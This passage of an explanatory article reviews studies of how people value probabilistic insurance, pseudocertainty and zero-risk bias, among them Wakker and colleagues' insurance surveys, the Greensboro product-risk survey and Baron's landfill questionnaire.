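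In the car and investment surveys, the researchers set the price of full cover and asked how much less people would pay for the other policy. People may have taken that question to mean that a noticeable discount was appropriate. In the house survey, the researchers asked for each price separately and found much the same reduction.

Wakker and colleagues also asked 57 MBA students in Chicago to value three policies on the $125,000 house. Relative to full cover, the median value was 95% for a policy that always paid 99% of the loss, but only 50% for one that paid the whole loss 99% of the time. Both policies pay the same amount on average, but a customer can lose at most $1,250 under the first and the entire house under the second, so a risk-averse person should prefer the first. But under the logarithmic utility function fitted to the $700 answer, their values would be within a dollar of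 each other.

### Can decision weights explain the drop?

Decision weights exaggerate very small chances, so prospect theory predicts a larger drop. To estimate its size, Wakker and colleagues used a weighting function proposed by the economist Drazen Prelec:

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^0.65)

A fire has a probability of 0.5% and a weight of about 5.20%, while a fire followed by an unpaid claim has a probability of 0.005% and a weight of about 1.18%. The policy therefore cuts the probability of an uncompensated fire by 99% but its weight by only 77%. If people value money in proportion to its amount, the policy is worth 77% as much as full cover, or about $541 to someone who would pay $700 for full cover.

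The function predicts the $700 itself much less accurately. On the same assumptions, full cover would be worth 5.2% of $125,000, or about $6,500, which is more than nine times the median answer.

The calculation also works only if people merge the two stages of chance before weighting them. If they weight the stages separately, the 1% chance of no payment gets a weight of about 7%, and the price falls by only that much. People apparently did not merge the stages in Kahneman and Tversky's Problem 10, so the theory has to explain why they would here. *Probability weighting and insurance demand in a unified framework* (Jaspersen, Peter and Ragin, 2022) cites a 2021 experiment by Lambregts and colleagues in which a model that merges the stages explained insurance choices better than one that keeps them separate.

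Jaspersen and colleagues raise a more serious difficulty. Decision weights can explain why people would pay less for full cover when the insurer might default, but customers often also choose how much cover to buy. Giving extra weight to a fire favours buying more cover, because it makes money after a fire more valuable. Giving extra weight to an unpaid claim favours buying less, but this effect is usually weaker at realistic default rates.

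They estimated preferences from a laboratory experiment and applied them to a 1% risk of loss, with a premium 10% above the average payout. On average, decision weights predicted more cover than expected utility theory did, as long as the insurer paid at least 5% of claims. In experiments, however, people facing a risk that the insurer would not pay have bought less insurance than expected utility theory predicts. Decision weights may partly explain the 1997 answers, but they make this finding harder to explain.

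### An experiment with real payoffs

The surveys were hypothetical, and Wakker and colleagues defended this by arguing that researchers learn more from imagined large losses than from real losses of pennies. In *An incentive-compatible experiment on probabilistic insurance*, Zimmer, Gründl and colleagues (2014) used a large sum of real money. They told 181 people in Germany to imagine inheriting a coin collection worth €800, with a 5% risk of theft. One participant, drawn at random at the end, would have the real collection and receive its value in cash, while everyone else's would turn out to be a forgery.

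Each person stated the most they would pay for four policies, which differed only in the chance that the insurer would not pay. The seller had already put a price for each policy in a sealed envelope. Anyone who offered at least that much would buy the policy at the seller's price, so people had no reason to offer more or less than the policy was worth to them. Thirteen people did not want insurance at all. The other 168 gave these answers:

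| Chance of no payment | Median offer | Mean offer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | €54 | €92 |
| 1% | €49 | €69 |
| 2% | €40 | €57 |
| 3% | €29 | €46 |

A 1% default risk reduced the median by 9% and the mean by 25%. The median fell much less than in the 1997 surveys, but still several times more than expected utility theory allows. At a 3% risk, the median and mean were both down by about half, although the average payout fell only from €40 to €38.80.

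It is less clear that certainty itself caused the lower offers. If people gave special weight to a guarantee, the first percentage point of default risk should have reduced their offers the most. With a 5% risk of theft, Prelec's function implies that offers for the three risky policies should fall by 18%, 23% and 26% in total, with most of the drop at the first step. The mean offer fell most at the first step, by €23, and then by €12 and €11. But the median fell by €5, €9 and €11, which looks more like a growing dislike of default risk than a special weight on having none.

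The €800 was also a weaker incentive than it seems, because each person had only a 1 in 181 chance of owning the real collection. The four policies appeared together on one screen, which may have drawn attention to the one feature that differed.

### Distrust of the insurer

People might offer less because they distrust a company that admits it may not pay. They may suspect it is in financial trouble or will look for excuses to reject claims. But the distrust would have to be strong for someone who follows expected utility theory to reduce their offer from $700 to $500. They would have to expect the insurer to refuse about 29% of claims.

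The random-digit wording makes that belief hard to justify, because it gives an exact chance of refusal that does not depend on the company's finances or on how it reads the contract. A customer could still suspect the company of rigging the draw. In the coin experiment, Zimmer and colleagues had the owner of the real collection draw a ball from a bingo cage to decide whether the insurer would pay, so the insurer had no discretion. Distrust is therefore a poor explanation for most of the drop in these studies.

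The risk of nonpayment could matter much more in real markets, where insurers dispute and delay claims and customers seldom know how likely a default is. In a preliminary study, Zimmer and colleagues asked people to interpret a BBB rating from Standard & Poor's, which corresponded to a 0.3% chance of default in a year. The average guess was 8%, although the median was 1%. Some customers who leave an insurer after a rating downgrade may therefore be overestimating the probability of default, rather than knowing it and giving it too much weight.

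### Full cover against part of the risk

Ordinary insurance also might not pay, because policies exclude events such as wars and any insurer can fail, but sellers seldom describe it that way. Kahneman and Tversky compared probabilistic insurance with what they called contingent insurance, which is certain to cover one kind of loss, such as theft, but does not cover another, such as fire. They conjectured that people would prefer contingent insurance even when both policies left the same probability of an uncovered loss.

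Tversky and Kahneman (1981) call the appeal of this kind of conditional guarantee pseudocertainty in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. As evidence, they describe a then unpublished study of a hypothetical vaccine. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985) report the results in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*. Half of the college students read that a disease would affect 20% of the population and that a vaccine protected half of the people who received it. The others read that the disease had two strains, each affecting 10% of the population, and that the vaccine gave complete protection against one and none against the other.

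Both vaccines reduce a person's risk from 20% to 10%. Yet 57% of the students said they would get the vaccine that gave complete protection against one of two strains, compared with 40% for the vaccine described as protecting half of its recipients. This difference is harder to defend than Allais's choices, because a person can reject the independence axiom and still accept that two descriptions of the same risk call for the same decision. Some students may have assumed things the descriptions didn't say, such as that a second vaccine could deal with the other strain.

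People may be attracted to the figure of 100% even when it is not a probability. In *100% of anything looks good*, Li found that 470 participants preferred a vaccine that was 100% effective against infections causing 70% of cancer cases to one that was 70% effective against infections causing all of them. In a second study, with 129 people, vaccines with 100% for either effectiveness or range of targets were more popular than vaccines that were below 100% on both.

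In three vaccine studies, Silverstein, Bjälkebring and colleagues (2019, *Numeracy, Pseudocertainty, and the 100% Effect*) found no 100% effect apart from pseudocertainty. Telling people a vaccine's overall effectiveness reduced the pseudocertainty effect among those who were better with numbers. Pictographs, which show quantities as groups of symbols, reduced it regardless of numerical ability.

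## Paying to eliminate a risk instead of reducing it

People who like a vaccine that completely removes one part of a risk may also pay more to eliminate a risk than for an equal reduction that leaves some risk. The extra amount is a certainty premium. Measuring it requires knowing what equal reductions in a risk should be worth to someone who follows expected utility theory.

Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1987), in *An Investigation of the Rationality of Consumer Valuations of Multiple Health Risks*, worked this out for household products that can injure their users. In the simplest case there is one injury, with probability p. For a very small cut in p, the most a person should pay per unit of probability is:

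(utility when healthy − utility when injured) / [(1 − p)h + pi]

Here h is the utility of an extra dollar to a healthy person and i is its utility to an injured one. The model assumes that h is larger. The top line is the benefit of avoiding the injury, and the bottom line is the expected utility lost by giving up a dollar. As p falls, the person is more likely to be healthy and so to value the dollar more. Paying for earlier cuts in the risk also leaves the person poorer. For both reasons, each further cut should be worth slightly less than the one before.

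For small risks, the value of each successive cut of the same size should decline very little. If the chance of injury falls from 15 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000, that change in risk alters the value of a further cut by at most about 0.1%. Someone who pays a dollar or two for each cut should value them almost equally.

### Russian roulette

Kahneman and Tversky describe a case from the economist Richard Zeckhauser, in which someone forced to play Russian roulette can pay to have one bullet removed. They write that most people feel they would pay much more to go from one bullet to none than from four to three, although both changes reduce the chance of death by one in six. They offer this as an intuition, without survey figures.

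Standard theory suggests the reverse, because people who will probably die have less use for their money. If money is worthless to the dead, we can set the utility of death at 0 and the utility of surviving with all one's money at 1. With one bullet in the gun, expected utility is 5/6. Removing the bullet guarantees survival, so the player should pay up to the amount that lowers the utility of surviving to 5/6.

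With four bullets, the player's expected utility is 2/6. Removing one raises the chance of survival to 3/6, so the player should be willing to pay up to the amount that lowers the utility of surviving to 2/3, because 3/6 × 2/3 = 2/6. The player should therefore give up to a third of the utility of surviving to go from four bullets to three, but only up to a sixth to go from one to none.

The argument is weaker for people with heirs. If a dollar is as useful to the family after the player's death as to the living player, removing either bullet is worth about the same. A parent whose children would badly need the money could even have good reason to pay more to remove the last bullet. Kahneman and Tversky instead attribute the preference to decision weights, which change sharply for probabilities near zero.

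### The Greensboro survey

Viscusi and colleagues tested their benchmark on more than 1,500 people at a shopping mall and a hardware store in Greensboro, North Carolina. Each person looked at either a fictitious insecticide priced at $10 a bottle or a fictitious toilet cleaner priced at $2. The interviewer explained that misuse caused two kinds of injury, with 15 of each currently occurring for every 10,000 bottles.

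The insecticide could cause inhalation poisoning and skin poisoning. The toilet cleaner could cause eye burns, and gassing if mixed with bleach. For households with children under five, the researchers replaced skin poisoning or eye burns with child poisoning.

People then stated how much more they would pay for equally effective versions with lower risks. Three of these eliminated one kind of injury, the other kind, or both. Two more reduced both kinds by 5 or by 10. The differences between the average answers give the value of each successive cut of 5 in both injuries:

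| Product and household | People | 15 to 10 | 10 to 5 | 5 to 0 | Valued "5 to 0" above "10 to 5" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecticide, no young children | 672 | $1.04 | $0.34 | $2.41 | 65% |
| Insecticide, young children | 113 | $1.84 | $0.54 | $5.71 | 75% |
| Toilet cleaner, no young children | 551 | $0.65 | $0.19 | $0.83 | 59% |
| Toilet cleaner, young children | 183 | $0.99 | $0.24 | $0.99 | 61% |

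Three groups valued the cut to zero more than either of the other cuts. Parents buying toilet cleaner valued it the same as the cut from 15 to 10. No more than 11% of any group valued the cut to zero less than the cut just before it.

People valued the cut from 10 to 5 at 67% to 76% less than the cut from 15 to 10. Viscusi and colleagues took this drop as support for their model, but the model implies a drop of only a fraction of 1%. Doubling the reduction from 5 injuries of each kind to 10 raised the average price by only 24% to 32%. People seem to have named one amount for a safer product and a much larger amount for a safe one, with little regard for how much safer the product was.

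The averages also allow a comparison that Viscusi and colleagues did not make. Insecticide buyers without young children would pay $2.05 to eliminate all 15 inhalation poisonings, but only $1.37 to prevent ten inhalation and ten skin poisonings. The severity of inhalation poisoning can't explain this, because the same people would also pay more, $1.85, to eliminate the 15 skin poisonings. In seven of the eight comparisons of this kind across the four groups, people would pay more to eliminate 15 injuries than to prevent 20, though in two cases only seven cents more. In the exception, parents would pay $0.92 to eliminate gassing and $1.23 to prevent ten injuries of each kind. A manufacturer guided by these prices would often choose the product that prevents fewer injuries.

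### Why the last cut is worth more

Viscusi and colleagues give three possible reasons for a certainty premium:

- Eliminating a risk spares people the anxiety and the effort of thinking about it.
- People may overestimate small risks but judge a zero risk correctly, so they exaggerate how much the last cut removes.
- Decision weights are larger than the probabilities for small risks, but fall to zero when the risk does.

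Kahneman and Tversky note that, outside the laboratory, people may both overestimate a small risk and give it too much weight.

Viscusi and colleagues doubted that relief from anxiety was the main cause. If people were paying to stop worrying about the product, eliminating both injuries should have been worth more to them than the sum of eliminating each one alone. But insecticide buyers without young children would pay $3.78 to eliminate both injuries and a total of $3.90 to eliminate each separately. Parents buying insecticide would pay $8.09 for both and a total of $6.98 for each separately, but their answers varied so much that the gap could easily be chance. None of the study's four differences of this kind was statistically significant.

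This counts against worry as an explanation only if the worry is about the product as a whole, since a person can stop worrying about gassing while still worrying about eye burns. The result also may not generalize. Ritov, Baron and Hershey (1993), in *Framing effects in the evaluation of multiple risk reduction*, found that people especially valued reducing a risk to zero, and valued it even more when another risk would also go to zero.

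Prelec's weighting function, which he published years after the survey, gives a rough test of the third reason. The calculation here is new and comes from neither paper. With the exponent of 0.65 that Wakker and colleagues used for insurance, an injury has a weight of about 0.034 at a risk of 15 in 10,000, 0.030 at 10 and 0.024 at 5. Cutting the risk from 15 to 10 therefore removes a weight of about 0.004, cutting it from 10 to 5 removes about 0.006, and cutting it from 5 to 0 removes about 0.024.

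On these figures, the cut to zero should be worth about four times as much as the cut from 10 to 5, and in the survey it was worth between four and eleven times as much. But the function also implies that the cut from 10 to 5 should be worth more than the cut from 15 to 10, and in every group it was worth much less. Decision weights can explain the high value of the cut to zero but not the low value of the cut from 10 to 5, which suggests that people also respond weakly to the size of a reduction.

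The prices were hypothetical, and Viscusi and colleagues did not design the survey to estimate how much the public would actually pay. They also kept the starting risk at 15 for everyone, because changing it might have made the story less believable, so nobody put a price on going from 5 to 0 for a product that already had a risk of 5. For the insecticide, interviewers first asked people to price the elimination of inhalation poisoning, which may have made the partial reductions look poor by comparison.

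People's answers about increases in risk are another reason for caution. Viscusi and colleagues asked what discount would persuade people to accept one more injury of each kind per 10,000 bottles. Depending on the group, between 62% and 77% said they would not buy the product at any price. Many of them had been willing to pay only a modest amount to avoid five injuries of each kind, so the survey probably did not measure a consistent price for risk.

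### Cleaning up two landfills

A certainty premium is not necessarily a mistake. Zero-risk bias is easier to criticize, because people who show it accept a higher total risk to eliminate one part of it. Baron, Gowda and Kunreuther (1993), in *Attitudes toward managing hazardous waste*, tested for it by mailing a questionnaire to American judges, legislators, oil and chemical executives, economists, environmentalists and experts on waste policy. They received 433 replies, with return rates ranging from 9% for legislators to 45% for judges.

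In one question, landfills were contaminating the groundwater of two cities. The larger city had 2 million people and would have 8 cases of cancer a year, and the smaller had 1 million people and would have 4. Funds were limited, and respondents ranked three plans:

| Plan | Larger city | Smaller city | Cases prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly clean both sites | 8 to 4 | 4 to 2 | 6 |
| Completely clean the smaller city's site and partly clean the other | 8 to 6 (or 7) | 4 to 0 | 6 (or 5) |
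| Concentrate on the larger city's site and partly clean the other | 8 to 3 | 4 to 3 | 6 |

For half of the respondents, all three plans prevented six cases, and 18% ranked complete clean-up of the smaller site first. This is weak evidence of a bias, because that plan prevented as many cases as the others and random ranking would have put it first a third of the time.

For the other half, complete clean-up prevented one fewer case than the other plans. Only 11% ranked it first, but 42% did not rank it last, and Baron and colleagues counted all 42% as showing zero-risk bias. That group probably includes people with other motives. For example, someone who cares about equal treatment would rank partly cleaning both sites first, because it takes both cities from 4 cases per million people to 2, and might then rank the other two plans without much thought. The 11% is a better estimate of how many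 people preferred to eliminate one risk even if it meant one more case of cancer.

Legislators, judges and environmentalists showed the bias most often, and economists and waste experts least often. Baron and colleagues warned that their conclusions about bias were tentative because a mailed questionnaire can't reveal why people answered as they did. Reducing harm to people was also not everyone's only aim. When the waste was described as completely harmless to people, 17% of respondents still wanted the company to clean it up regardless of the cost, and some of them may have been thinking of animals.

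Baron and colleagues suggested that zero-risk bias might help to explain why Superfund, the American programme for cleaning up hazardous waste, required complete clean-ups. In *Are Risk Regulators Rational*, Viscusi and Hamilton examined decisions at 130 Superfund sites and found that regulators' risk targets depended largely on political factors and on biases in how they perceived risk. These biases were consistent with anchoring (staying too close to an initial figure) and with judging risks by how easily examples come to mind. Regulators also treated risks to hypothetical future residents like risks to people already living there. These findings help to explain inefficient clean-ups, but they are not evidence that regulators prefer zero risk for its own sake.

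### Does the bias depend on the method?

How the options are described affects what people choose. In one experiment, Ritov and colleagues let people choose between reducing one risk by a large amount and reducing two risks by smaller, equal amounts, with the same overall effect. When the researchers described the reductions as gains from the present situation, people preferred to reduce both risks equally, unless one of them could be eliminated. When they described the remaining risks as losses compared with having no risk, more people were indifferent.

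Schneider, Streicher and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Zero-Risk Bias*, tested whether the bias was an artefact of method. In their first study, 121 German students received a piece of candy, then played a lottery to double or lose it. They had to draw one ball from each of two pots of 40, and a losing ball from either pot lost the game. One pot held 2 losing balls and the other held 8 or 12. Before drawing, students could remove both losing balls from the safer pot or all but 2 of the losing balls from the riskier one.

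Only 14% of the students chose to make the safer pot completely safe, which left a 20% or 30% chance of losing, compared with 9.75% if they improved the riskier pot. The same students then read about a company that might transfer them away from their family and friends. They could reduce the chance of a move to one site from 20% or 30% to 5%, or the chance of a move to another site from 5% to zero. This time, 47% chose zero, although that left them at least twice as likely to have to move as the other option did. In both tasks, the share choosing zero was about the same whether the larger risk started at 20% or 30%.

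When another 40 students read about the lottery without playing it, 37.5% chose to eliminate the smaller risk. Drawing real balls may make people think about the whole game, but this is uncertain because Schneider and colleagues did not assign students to the two versions at random. Most students in the written version studied mathematics, engineering or science, compared with about a fifth of those who played.

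The subject of the decision also mattered. In the third study, 40% of people chose the zero-risk option in a social problem, 33% in a financial one and about 11% in a health one. In the fourth, 50 students imagined giving first aid to two people, one with a 30% risk of dying and the other with a 5% risk. Devoting all their time and dressings to one person would cut that person's risk, from 30% to 5% or from 5% to zero. Only 4% gave everything to the less injured person, and many cited fairness to explain their decisions.

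One of the tasks did not measure zero-risk bias, because the zero-risk choice was also the best one available. People had two pots with 50 winning balls each and had to distribute ten losing balls between them before drawing one ball from each. Schneider and colleagues counted the 31% who put all ten in one pot as choosing zero risk. But that arrangement gives an 83.3% chance of drawing two winning balls, compared with 82.6% for an even split.

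The other tasks suggest that the bias is more than a product of one method but depends heavily on the situation. Students who chose zero in the lottery were not significantly more likely to choose it in the transfer problem, so the bias does not look like a stable trait. Cantarelli, Belle and Belardinelli (2020), in *Behavioral Public HR*, found that zero-risk bias also influenced the health-policy decisions of public managers and employees.

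### Good reasons to go to zero

Eliminating a risk sometimes has benefits that reducing it lacks. Suppose a town must spend $200,000 a year testing its groundwater for as long as any contamination remains. Only a reduction from 2 cancer cases to 0 would end the testing, so the town should pay up to $200,000 a year more for that than for a reduction from 4 to 2, even if it gives no special weight to certainty. The landfill question included no such savings, but some respondents may have assumed them.

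Eliminating a risk can also prevent its return. After smallpox was eradicated, countries could stop vaccinating the public against it. A disease that survives at a low level can spread again if people stop taking precautions. Ritov and colleagues found that people valued eliminating a risk less when its source remained, which makes sense if they feared the risk would come back.

These benefits often depend on eliminating the whole risk. A household with a toilet cleaner that can't produce gas must still keep it out of people's eyes. If the Greensboro shoppers had mainly been paying to stop taking precautions, they should have offered an extra premium for eliminating both injuries, but there was no clear sign that they did.

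Relief from worry is also a benefit, and Viscusi and colleagues accept that paying for it can be rational. *Patient perspectives on patient similarity-based risk communication for uncontrolled type 2 diabetes* describes interviews in which several patients wanted their risk of complications to be zero and found even 1% worrying. One pointed out that 1% of ten thousand people is a hundred. Someone who worries as much about a 1% risk as about a 3% risk will get no comfort from a reduction from 3% to 1%, but may get a great deal from a reduction from 1% to zero.

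Relief is a weaker reason to eliminate one part of a risk when a larger part remains. In the transfer problem, a student who ruled out one site could still face a 30% chance of having to leave family and friends, while the other option would have cut the total chance to 10%. Relief could justify ruling out the site only if knowing that it was impossible comforted the student enough to outweigh being three times as likely to move.
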